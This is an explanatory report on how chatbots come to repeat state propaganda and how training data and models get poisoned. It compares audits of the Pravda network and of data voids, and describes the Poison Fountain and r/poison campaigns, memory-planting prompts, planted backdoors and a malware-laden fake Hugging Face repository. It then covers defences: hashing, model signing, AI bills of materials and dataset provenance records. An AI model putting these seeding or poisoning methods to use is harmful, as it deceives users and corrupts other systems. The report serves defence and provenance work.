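The most widely quoted figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. The network consists of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites and published 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, NewsGuard tested the chatbots on 15 false stories that the sites had spread since April 2022.

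Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) doubted the figure and ran their own test, reported in *LLMs grooming or data voids*. They put 13 prompts about Kremlin claims to four chatbots, running each prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

Demos, a British think tank, tested AI chatbots on 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation is a fake human-rights group started by the late leader of Russia's Wagner mercenaries, and the US and the EU have sanctioned it. According to Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026), 16.6% of the chatbots' answers endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate side of a debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions,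 and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested language models on topics that hardly any mainstream outlet covers. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of its answers, and Mistral Large, a French model, did so in 71%.

The largest of the five audits comes from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research organisation in Riga. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analysed 18,263 answers that AI search assistants gave during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election, and counted how often the answers cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced.

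| Audit | Questions | Systems | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false stories from Pravda sites | 10 chatbots | Answers that repeated the story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 prompts in English | 4 chatbots, 416 answers | Answers that supported the claim; answers that cited a Pravda site | 5%; 8% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims from one sanctioned group, in 3 languages | 5 models, about 3,000 answers | Answers that endorsed the claim or treated it as legitimate | 16.6% |
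| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 2 models, 128 answers each | Answers that repeated the claim, with or without a warning | 70% and 71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | Questions about an election | 4 search assistants, 18,263 answers | Answers that cited a hostile-state source | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |

### Why the figures differ

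Much of the spread in these figures comes from the choice of questions. Alyukov and colleagues used five prompts from NewsGuard's audit, five that closely followed obscure stories on Pravda sites, and three about well-known claims that reputable media had debunked. Each prompt produced 32 answers, so the share that cited a Pravda site works out at about 9% for NewsGuard's prompts, 12.5% for the obscure stories and 0% for the well-known claims. A different mix of the same prompts could have produced an overall figure anywhere from 0% to 12.5%.

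GDI asked only about obscure claims. One was that Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, a claim that Russian state-aligned sites had reported and mainstream outlets had not. The NATO centre's questions about an election are probably the closest to what ordinary people ask.

The wording of the questions also affects the results. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts and for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters. *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin about the Demos audit, reports second-hand that NewsGuard confirmed to Swiss reporters that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood in the question to fail. The think tank ISD audited four chatbots in five languages and found that questions biased in Russia's favour were more likely to bring up Russian state sources. Some real users do ask leading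 questions, so testing them is fair, but the resulting rate applies to people who already half believe the claim.

The studies also differ in what they count. GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the chatbot then questioned it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. The last two figures are the ones to compare with the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found. NewsGuard's 33% may need a similar correction, because Alyukov and colleagues say it includes answers in which the chatbot flagged the claim as disinformation.

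A chatbot can cite a site without endorsing its claims. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, Google's Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, while nearly all the citations of Pravda sites came from Microsoft's Copilot. Only four of the 34 answers with a Pravda link used it to support the claim. The other 30 are not entirely reassuring, because only one identified the site as a source of disinformation and about a third presented it as part of "conflicting reports".

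News coverage often fails to distinguish citing a state source from repeating propaganda. ISD found that almost a fifth of answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state, but *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds* (Desmarais, 2025) reported that a fifth of answers contained Russian propaganda. An answer can link to a state news agency and still be accurate, for example when it gives the right date for an election. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found the answers in their audit generally factual, although the assistants rarely told users that a source belonged to a state. Reporters Without Borders used an even looser measure, checking whether chatbots give users access to content from RT and Sputnik, two outlets that the EU blocks. Most did, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

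Counting citations can also understate the problem. GDI noticed that Claude searched the web in two ways and cited sources in only one of them, so its researchers had to read each answer to work out which sources Claude had used.

In the Latvian audit, assistants cited hostile-state sources nearly nine times as often in Russian as in Latvian. During Sweden's election the rate for Russian was 20.9%, so the Russian-language media in Latvia explain only part of the gap. Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* (2026), a collection of smaller audits, shows the same pattern. Russian state-linked media appeared in the search results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and none of the 98 matching answers in English, though Policy Genome warns that a page's presence in the search results does not prove that the model read it. An audit in English alone, like the one by Alyukov and colleagues, cannot detect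 this difference. If some of the pharmacy's customers write in Russian, the chain will learn little about the answers they get by testing the assistant in English.

The audits covered different products as well as different years. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested GPT-4.1 Mini, which it had offered only to developers, not in ChatGPT, and has since retired. Mistral said that the raw model in the test lacks the reasoning and scanning built into its finished assistant. These are good reasons not to apply the 16.6% to people who use ChatGPT, but they offer little reassurance to deployers, because companies like the pharmacy build their assistants on this kind of raw model.

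The questions, the counting method and the models all changed between the 5% result in 2025 and the 70% result in 2026, so the increase doesn't show that chatbots are getting worse. Repeating old questions on new models also gives unclear results. In a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot both rejected the claims in two of NewsGuard's earlier prompts and linked to fact-checkers. The models may have improved, or they may have had reliable fact-checks to find, since publicity about an audit can help correct the answers it measured.

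Chatbots also answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken Volnoye, and the answers ranged from "no evidence" to a flat statement that it had. Repeating a question shows how stable the answer is, but it reveals little about how the chatbot answers other questions. The 416 answers that Alyukov and colleagues collected are therefore much weaker evidence than answers to 416 different prompts would be.

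These percentages don't measure the chance that an ordinary user will get a false answer. Alyukov and colleagues point out that the user has to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic, and the chatbot's safeguards then have to fail. If, hypothetically, one question in 10,000 were of this kind and the chatbot failed on a third of those, users would get a false answer about once in 30,000 questions. Only the AI companies have the data to work out how often users really ask such questions, and Alyukov and colleagues ask them to publish it in aggregate. The audits also don't measure how many people believed an answer or acted on it.

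### Deliberate seeding and data voids

NewsGuard and its critics also disagree about why chatbots use these sites. NewsGuard attributes it to deliberate seeding, in which someone floods the web with text so that language models will pick it up. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, named this "LLM grooming". Alyukov and colleagues instead blame data voids, which are topics with so little reliable material that unreliable sources dominate search results.

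There is good evidence that people try to seed chatbots. According to the technology news site The Decoder, one Pravda site gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which is very few for such a large operation if its owners wanted human readers. Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". The quotation is better evidence of the aim than of success, since Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, as Alyukov and colleagues note.

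Other governments and many companies have similar aims. AIthropology Lab's *Manufacturing the source to manufacture the answer* (2026) describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which looks like an American think tank and published 124 reports totaling more than 560,000 words in nine days. *The Guardian* found no legal entity, named staff or address behind it. According to Hanover's funding page and US foreign-agent filings, a company called Piro distributes Hanover's material for Havas Media Germany, which acts for the Israeli government's advertising agency. Hanover says its funder does not choose its topics or approve its conclusions. *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026) reported that AI wrote the essays.

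*Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* (Novak, 2026) connects the case with generative engine optimisation, the business of getting content into chatbots' answers. Miller, a co-author of the Demos audit, reports in *AI Manipulation* (2026) that more than 50 companies sell this service. Their customers are usually ordinary brands. Some companies go further, and Microsoft identified more than 50 prompts from 31 companies that aimed to plant instructions in assistants' memory.

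The technical evidence of intent is weaker. Miller reports that 98% of the pages Demos examined in the Foundation's network gave AI crawlers unlimited permission to extract text, and regards this as a sign that someone configured them for machines. The setting lets search engines show an excerpt of any length, and the blog flyingpenguin replies that a standard WordPress plugin adds it automatically. The blog found it on Demos's own page about the audit. Novak's article on the news site Gizmodo also has it, so the setting can't be used to distinguish a propaganda site from an ordinary publisher.

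Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda sites would turn up in answers to all kinds of questions. They turned up only for narrow questions, which suggests that the chatbots cited them for lack of anything better. However, seeding could produce the same pattern. A propagandist who invents a scandal also creates the data void around it, because no reliable outlet has reported an event that never happened. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, describes false stories about Ukrainian corruption with very specific names, such as the "Vuni Palace hotel and casino" in Cyprus. Few reliable pages connect that name with Ukrainian corruption, so someone who asks about the two together will probably get the invented story. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people may create some voids artificially. In those cases, seeding and data voids are parts of the same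 explanation, because a false page is most likely to reach an answer when no other pages compete with it.

The Latvian audit fits neither account well. The covert Pravda network supplied only 1% of the citations of hostile-state sources, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, where there should be no void. They also did not become more common before the election, as they might have in a coordinated campaign. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that the citations result mainly from how assistants choose sources in each language. Because this audit is the largest and its questions are the least contrived, it is the best evidence on what voters are likely to see, and it suggests that covert networks supply only a small part of that material.

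Excluding known propaganda sites may do little to stop a model from repeating their false claims. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to avoid and compared 34 matched pairs of answers. The listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and for one with it. But 10 of the 34 answers agreed with the false claim in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to be meaningful. The sample is small, but if the result holds, Claude probably found the same claims on sites outside the list. Demos found that the models cited the Foundation's material through 437 different links, which made a single source look like many and would make this explanation likely.

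The pharmacy could face data voids on non-political topics. When a new supplement comes on sale, the seller's product page may be the only text about it in the document store. If a customer asks whether the supplement is safe to take with blood thinners, the assistant has no other page to check the seller's claims against, whether those claims are deliberately false or just optimistic.

### Why the audits mostly measure retrieval

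These audits do not show that propaganda has entered any model's parameters. Most of the systems search the web while answering, and some failures happened too fast for training to be the cause. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating reporters. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the claim, though Claude was not. Despite the post's title, the chatbots must have found the page by searching, since developers do not retrain and release models overnight.

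The same reasoning applies to more serious cases. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. By 2 November, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated the video's false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Mistral's answers about Volnoye concerned an event that Russian media had reported only weeks before.

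NewsGuard describes the Pravda network as infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", and Miller says that this kind of manipulation works "without touching the model at all". flyingpenguin objects that Demos never checked whether the models it tested were repeating claims learned in training. The links in the answers make retrieval the more likely explanation, but the objection is sound because a model can attach a link to a claim it learned in training. Researchers can test for this by asking the same questions with web search switched off, since any error that remains must come from the model's parameters.

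Policy Genome ran some of its tests without search. It asked Qwen3.7 Plus, a Chinese model, why Romania had annulled the first round of its 2024 presidential election. In two of three test rounds, the model confirmed the annulment in Russian but denied it in English and Romanian. Since no search was involved, the error came from the model itself. It is not evidence of poisoning, because a model can learn a fact in one language and miss it in another without any attacker.

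Pages that people write for retrieval today may also end up in the next model's training data. Hershkovitz cites investigations that found more than 1,900 links to Pravda sites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, including 922 in Russian and 580 in Ukrainian, and concludes that the operation "successfully poisons AI training data". The links show that the material reached a source that developers commonly train on, but not that any developer kept it or that it changed a model. To show that it changed a model, someone would have to find the claims in the model's answers with search switched off, and then show that a similar model trained without those pages does not make them.

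Volume is unlikely to be the obstacle. In nine days, the Hanover Institute produced more text than was in the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. But those documents all taught the same response to the same rare trigger, whereas a propaganda article competes with all the other training text on its subject. The vaccine experiment by Alber and colleagues suggests that this competition is weakest on subjects that few people write about. If so, a data void that produces misleading search results today could also mislead models trained later.

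### Attempts to change what a model learns

The clearest case of outsiders changing a product by feeding it data is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay learned from its conversations and was meant to pick up the speech of 18- to 24-year-olds. Users organised to send it racist and inflammatory messages. Hershkovitz recounts that within 16 hours Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets and had begun posting Holocaust denial. Microsoft shut it down, apologised and blamed a "coordinated attack" on a vulnerability that it never described in technical terms. People outside Microsoft therefore can't tell how much of the behaviour Tay had learned and how much came from a simpler flaw.

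Tay is a poor guide to current assistants because their parameters normally stay fixed during a conversation. The closest current equivalent is an assistant that a company regularly fine-tunes on customers' chats. The pharmacy would repeat Microsoft's mistake, though more slowly, if it trained its assistant on its 28,000 old chats without anyone reading them.

In January 2026, a group that calls itself Poison Fountain began publicly asking website owners to hide links in their pages that lead AI companies' crawlers to a "practically endless stream" of poisoned data. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) cites a report in *The Register* that the data is computer code with logic errors and other bugs. *The Register*'s source said that the group's members work for major US AI companies. The group says on its website that it wants to "inflict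 damage on machine intelligence systems".

When the project launched, Landymore wrote that it was unclear how many sites would take part and whether AI companies could easily remove the data. The experiments on general loss of quality suggest that the group faces a hard task, because that kind of damage depends on the share of bad data, and even 0.1% of a large dataset is billions of tokens. Faulty code is also already common on the web, so developers have reasons other than sabotage to guard against it. A few hundred documents that all taught the same trigger would worry a developer more than a much larger number of ordinary bugs.

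*Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (Gray, 2026) describes a Reddit group, r/poison, that started in the same month and had 46,000 followers by August. Such groups write false stories in the style of personal accounts, which AI companies value. They once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The members talk about poisoning models, but this was probably another case of retrieval, because a search summary draws on pages that the search engine has just found.

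### Confirmed cases, and why silence proves little

Lists of real-world poisoning often include experiments. Hershkovitz's memorandum presents four "real-world" case studies: Tay, the Pravda network, the attacks on Wikipedia and LAION, and an attack on a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The Wikipedia and LAION case was a research demonstration by Carlini and colleagues.

The warfarin case is also an experiment. Researchers altered the training data of a simple statistical model and changed the recommended dose for 75% of patients by an average of 93%. For a tenth of patients, the change was 359%. Dose changes this large would be lethal in a hospital, but the figures come from a research dataset and no patient took the doses. Hershkovitz labels the case as research in its heading but lists it under the title "Prominent Real-World Data Poisoning Case Studies".

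Only the Tay and Pravda network cases involved products in use, and the Pravda network evidence concerns retrieval. Elsewhere the memorandum attributes "several recent poisoning incidents" at public model repositories and AI services to contractors and companies aligned with states. Its footnote lists technical papers, surveys and a law article, but the text names no specific incident. A date, a product and a victim would help readers check whether an event took place.

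None of the four cases is a backdoor that an attacker planted in a commercial language model. Malware in a popular model repository and illegal images in the dataset LAION-5B are documented incidents, but neither involved a model learning a hidden behaviour. To confirm a planted backdoor, someone would have to find the trigger, show that the released model responds to it, and trace the response to data that an attacker inserted on purpose. Outsiders might manage the first two steps with luck, but usually only the developer has the training data needed for the third.

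A lack of confirmed cases offers little reassurance, because people are unlikely to notice and report them. Backdoors stay hidden in ordinary use and on standard tests, and Hershkovitz adds that defenders usually have no clean version of the model to compare with. A deployer who sees one bizarre answer will probably log it as an ordinary error, and a developer who discovers a backdoor has commercial reasons to remove it quietly.

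Hearing of no planted backdoors is strong evidence that none exist only if a backdoor would probably become public. Suppose someone starts with a 10% estimate that at least one widely used model contains a planted backdoor. If such a backdoor had a 90% chance of becoming public, hearing of none would cut the estimate to about 1%. If it had a 5% chance, the estimate would fall only to about 9.5%.

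Surveys of companies are an unreliable measure of how often data is poisoned. Companies can report only the attacks they have detected, so a survey will miss the rest. It can also overcount, because respondents may use "poisoning" for anything from a planted backdoor to a batch of mislabelled records. A survey is useful only if it defines the word and asks how the company established that a change to the data was deliberate.

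A better reason to think that attacks on training are rare is that attackers often have easier alternatives. The hot-dog journalist needed one page and 20 minutes, and could see the result the next day. Someone who targets pretraining has to wait months and may never find out whether the attack worked. A seller who wants the pharmacy's assistant to recommend a product this month would edit the product page. The argument is weaker for an attacker whose goal can't reliably be achieved through a web page, such as making an agent run a malicious program whenever it encounters a certain company's name. That attacker might accept a long wait and an uncertain result.

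## Recording and verifying where data and models come from

A developer who finds a backdoor can trace it to its source only if someone recorded where the training data came from. Developers need the same records to trace ordinary mistakes. If a pharmacist notices that the assistant gives a wrong dose, the pharmacy chain has to find out which of its 40,000 question-and-answer pairs mention that medicine, who wrote them and which versions of the assistant trained on them. Nobody can reliably reconstruct this from old emails a year later, so the chain has to keep its lineage record as it does the work.

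### What to log at each stage

At collection, the chain should record who supplied each batch, who accepted it, when it arrived, under what licence or contract, and the hash of the file as it arrived. For the contractor's 9,000 pairs, it should also include a code for each pair's writer, so that one bad pair doesn't make all 9,000 suspect, and a note of any pair that a language model wrote.

The cleaning record should name the program and version used, and list every pair changed or removed. Removals are easy to overlook because they leave nothing suspicious in the finished file. If a script drops 300 warnings about drug interactions as duplicates, only the list will show it. The NSA recommends saving each lasting change as a new entry, signed by the person who made the change.

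When people label data by judging or correcting examples, the provenance record needs to show who reviewed each example, which written instructions they followed and whether a second reviewer agreed. If the instructions turn out to contain an error, the record then shows which examples to review again.

The training record connects the data to the model by listing the hashes of the starting model, the dataset and the resulting model, along with the training code version and the settings. It includes the settings because the learning rate and the order of the examples affected how well the backdoors worked in experiments by Souly and colleagues. The chain's release record lists which model file went live, which tests it passed, who approved it and when it was in service. The document store keeps changing after release, so it needs a dated log of edits.

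NSA's May 2025 guidance (version 1.0), written with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and others, recommends keeping provenance records in a signed, append-only log, where people can add entries but can't change old ones undetected. Commonly, each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so anyone who edits an old entry has to recompute every later one. An administrator who controls the whole log could still do that. The organization can guard against this by sending the latest hash to its outside auditor every week.

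The 28,000 old chats contain customers' health details that the chain may have to delete, but entries in an append-only log can't be deleted. NSA accepts that organisations sometimes need to delete older material. The simplest solution is to log only an identifier and a hash for each chat and store the text elsewhere. NSA also recommends verifying the data store at the start of every training run and stopping the run for an audit if the check fails.

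### How a hash detects a changed file

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called a hash. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" in a single answer in the file produces a completely different hash. Nobody has published a practical way to make a second file that matches a given SHA-256 hash, so a match is very strong evidence that two files are identical.

Hashing each pair separately shows which pairs changed, while a single hash for the whole dataset shows only that something changed. Separate hashes also reveal deletions, because the hash of a deleted pair no longer matches anything in the file. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for all 40,000 pairs take up only 1.28 megabytes.

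The comparison is reliable only if the reference hash is trustworthy. If the hash is on the same download page as the file, someone who takes over the page can replace both. The comparison also can't reveal an error that was already in the file when the reference hash was computed, such as a wrong dose in the contractor's delivery.

Web crawls have no original version to hash, so the NSA suggests relying on agreement between sources, for example by accepting an image's caption only if the same pair appears on many websites. This makes an attack harder, but it works badly when one source appears under many links, as in the Demos audit.

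### How a signature ties a file to its publisher

A digital signature solves the problem of getting a trustworthy reference hash. The publisher has two keys, which are mathematically related long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and makes the public key available to everyone. Signing software computes the file's hash and uses the private key to produce a signature for it. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the hash, but only someone with the private key could have produced the signature.

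A model is usually a folder of files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Someone could change how the model behaves by altering a file other than the weights. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that puts the hashes of all the files into one list and signs the list. The list can also include datasets. The format comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, and works with any type of model file.

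Attackers can steal a private signing key that a publisher keeps for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes an alternative in which the publisher proves its identity through an online account and receives a short-lived certificate. A public log records each signature, so the publisher can notice signatures that somebody else made in its name.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition, recommends that publishers sign a model when training ends and again when they publish it, because a malicious insider could alter it in between. A signature made only at publication would cover the altered version. The guidance also advises users to verify the files after downloading them and, ideally, again just before loading them.

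Adoption of model signing has begun, mostly among publishers. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of OpenSSF's signing software in April 2025. Version 1.1.1 followed in October and was still the newest in May 2026, when OpenSSF's *model-signing 1.1.1* labelled it "Alpha". According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Red Hat's *Release Notes* list signing and verifying AI models as a technology preview, which customers can try before the company fully supports it. Signatures protect deployers only if someone checks them, and none of this evidence shows how many deployers verify what they download.

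A valid signature proves that the files have not changed since someone with the key signed them. CoSAI states that a signature guarantees nothing about a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Google (2023) acknowledged this when it first argued for signing models. In experiments where AI agents were attacked before signing, *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) traced every violation that followed a signed list of requirements to a list that was already corrupt. If a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned web pages and signs the result, the pharmacy will receive a poisoned model with a valid signature.

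### A fake at the top of the charts

A signature also has to come from the right publisher. In May 2026, a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter became the top trending entry on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the fake repository used OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script. On Windows computers, the script installed malware that stole passwords and other credentials.

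The fake appeared to have about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, says the numbers were almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the accounts that liked it had names following two automatic patterns. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) counts hundreds of malicious entries on Hugging Face and ClawHub, a site for agents' add-ons.

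This attack involved no poisoned training data, but it shows the limits of some common checks. A hash published by the impostor would have matched, because victims received the files the impostor had uploaded. The impostor could also have signed those files with a signature valid for the impostor's own account. Users of OpenSSF's software therefore state whose signature they expect. Checking for OpenAI's identity would have exposed the fake, provided the genuine release was signed. The pharmacy should get the expected identity from the developer's own website or from a contract, since anyone can write anything on a download page.

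### When the signed model is not the one people run

Many people who run open-weight models use a compressed copy, often one made by a stranger. Quantization compresses a model by rounding its parameters to fewer bits, so that it fits on cheaper hardware. This changes the weights, so the developer's signature no longer applies to them. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that every such change requires new hashes and a new signature.

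In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, to find out whether an outsider can confirm that a compressed copy is faithful to the original. The best test is to repeat the compression and see whether the result has the same hash. None of the 198 repositories with a suitable file recorded everything needed to do this. All lacked a full description of the software environment, partly because GGUF has no field for it.

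The result of zero out of 198 is less serious than it sounds. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories. Using only the publisher's description and source files, they matched one. They matched seven of the eight on an ordinary PC processor after supplying two missing details, which were the precision used for each part of the model and a compiler setting that affects rounding. Publishers could record both details with almost no effort. In a test on one model, using the setting that gave identical results on different machines raised perplexity by only 0.06%, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

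Signing the compressed copy would not be enough because, as Liu and Tsai point out, someone who adds a backdoor while compressing a model can sign the result as validly as anyone else. Even an exact match would not prove the copy safe, because an attacker could design the original weights so that honest compression brings out the bad behaviour. If the pharmacy needs a smaller model, it should download the signed original, compress it itself, log the settings and run its safety tests on the compressed version.

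### Linking datasets to models

Hashes and signatures identify files but do not show how the files relate to each other. An AI bill of materials records these relationships in a form that software can search. The idea comes from manufacturers' parts lists, which software companies adapted to list the components of a program. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) found that traditional bill-of-materials standards had no way to describe where a dataset came from, so AI needed an extended version.

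The two dominant standards are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP. SPDX added sections for AI models and datasets in version 3.0, released in April 2024. CycloneDX added support for machine-learning models in version 1.5 in 2023 and reached version 1.7 in October 2025. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) notes that both have formal recognition, SPDX as ISO/IEC 5962:2021 and CycloneDX as an Ecma standard. However, a buyer should ask which version a supplier follows, because the ISO text predates SPDX 3.0 and a supplier could follow it without describing any training data.

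Both standards give each component an identifier and can record how components are connected. In SPDX 3.0, for example, the pharmacy could list the third version of its assistant, the contractor's dataset and a "trained on" relationship between them. If the dataset later proves bad, the pharmacy can search for its identifier to find every model that used it. The entries should include hashes as well as names, because a supplier may change a file without renaming it. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) extends CycloneDX 1.5 and identifies each model by its SHA-256 hash.

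The information needed to fill in these documents is often missing. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an OWASP tool to generate a bill of materials for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. Only 39% of these bills of materials named a dataset, and 73% gave a licence. Almost all had something in the description field, but only 211 (0.2%) had a meaningful description.

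Some of the gaps probably come from the tool. It found no statement of intended use for any model, which is hard to believe because many publishers describe the intended use on the model's page. Erfan and colleagues also measured what information was available, not how many publishers supply their own bill of materials. The most important finding for a buyer is that every document had all the required fields, such as a format and a serial number. A bill of materials can therefore be formally valid and contain nothing about the training data.

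### Describing a dataset

A bill of materials can point to a dataset, but somebody still has to describe it. *Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2021 proposal by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, lists questions for the dataset's creator to answer in prose. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Mahari, Chen and colleagues summarise its headings as motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. A datasheet suits the pharmacy's 3,000 pairs from its own pharmacists, because the people who know the answers work there. Mahari and colleagues point out that datasheets become impractical for a model trained on hundreds of datasets, since someone has to read each datasheet separately.

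Croissant is a machine-readable alternative from the industry group MLCommons, which released version 1.0 in March 2024. A Croissant file lists a dataset's files, their hashes, its licence and the meaning of each column, so that training software can load the data without custom code. Hugging Face and Kaggle, another site for sharing data, generate these files automatically for many datasets. This has made the format common, but automatic generation can only copy what the uploader provided, and a dataset whose Croissant file has a blank or wrong licence still loads normally.

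The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, designed its Data Provenance Standards for organisations that buy and exchange data. Version 1.0.0, from July 2024, divides the information into source, provenance and use. This includes who issued the dataset, how they produced it and what the licence allows. The standards body OASIS has since set up a committee to develop the standards further. Of the three, this is the most useful for the pharmacy to attach to its contract with the supplier of the 9,000 pairs, because it covers permitted uses and earlier sources as well as file formats.

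In all three, the information comes from whoever fills in the form. A signature on a datasheet would show who made the statements and that nobody has changed them since, but a supplier can sign a false statement. NSA recommends asking suppliers of datasets and models for a formal certification that their products contain no known compromised data. Because this covers only known compromises, a supplier who never looked for poisoned data can sign it honestly. The pharmacy should ask what the supplier checked, how and when.

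### What happens without records

Licences are the best measure of how much information gets lost, because auditors can compare the licence on a download site with the one the creator chose. Mahari and colleagues traced 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular fine-tuning collections back to their original creators. GitHub had no licence information for 72% of them, Hugging Face for 69% and Papers with Code for 70%. The team searched papers, websites and repositories by hand and reduced the share with no licence information to about 30%.

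They also report that the three sites made 29%, 27% and 16% of the datasets seem less restricted than they were. These figures include datasets that had a restrictive licence but for which the site listed none, so they partly overlap with the figures for missing licences. In the same data, creators allowed only non-commercial or academic use of 432 datasets, but Hugging Face listed 122 of these (28%) as available for commercial use. Mahari and colleagues found that uploaders often mistook the licence for a project's code for the licence for its data.

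The audit is three years old, and documentation was already improving. In most years before 2022, 50% to 80% of new datasets had no licence, compared with 12% in 2023. But a later audit by the same initiative found that even an accurate licence can mislead. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) traced 3,916 datasets one step further back, to the terms of the websites and models that supplied their content.

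| Type of data | Share of content under a non-commercial licence | Share with a non-commercial restriction on at least one source |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 21% | 99.8% |
| Speech | 26% | 78% |
| Video | 33% | 99% |

For text, the restriction often arose because a commercial model, such as one of OpenAI's, had generated some of the content. OpenAI's terms forbid using its output to develop competing models. The 99.8% figure shows that a dataset's licence is not a reliable guide to the terms attached to its sources. It doesn't show that nearly all text datasets are illegal to use, because it is disputed whether such terms bind someone who only downloads the data. The pharmacy's contractor may have used a chatbot to write some of the 9,000 pairs, which is another reason to record who or what wrote each one.

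These audits examined rights rather than poisoning, and a properly licensed dataset can still contain false doses. They matter for security because repackaging that strips a dataset of its licence also removes the record of who wrote it. Mahari and colleagues found that the original sources were often lost after several rounds of copying and merging. People who can't establish who owns the text are unlikely to find out who altered it.

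LAION-5B shows how hard it is to correct a problem once a dataset has spread. The German non-profit LAION published it in 2022 as a list of more than five billion captioned image links. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the links led to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset that month. It compared the dataset's links and image hashes with lists from child-protection organisations, removed 2,236 links, and published the new version as Re-LAION-5B in August 2024.

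In a download check, a matching hash confirms that a file is the expected one, but in this clean-up a match meant that something was wrong, because the child-protection lists contain hashes of known illegal images. Such lists can be used to find only material that somebody has already identified. On the day before Thiel's report, LAION could probably have certified in good faith that its dataset contained no known compromised data.

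Withdrawing the list did not change models already trained on the images. The best known was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on part of LAION-5B. Thiel recommended that sites stop distributing models based on it that lacked added safeguards. The company Runway removed its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, but by then people had downloaded the model many times and built others from it. Lineage records would have let the owners of those later models find out that their models were affected, but would not have undone the training.

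### A record for the pharmacy assistant

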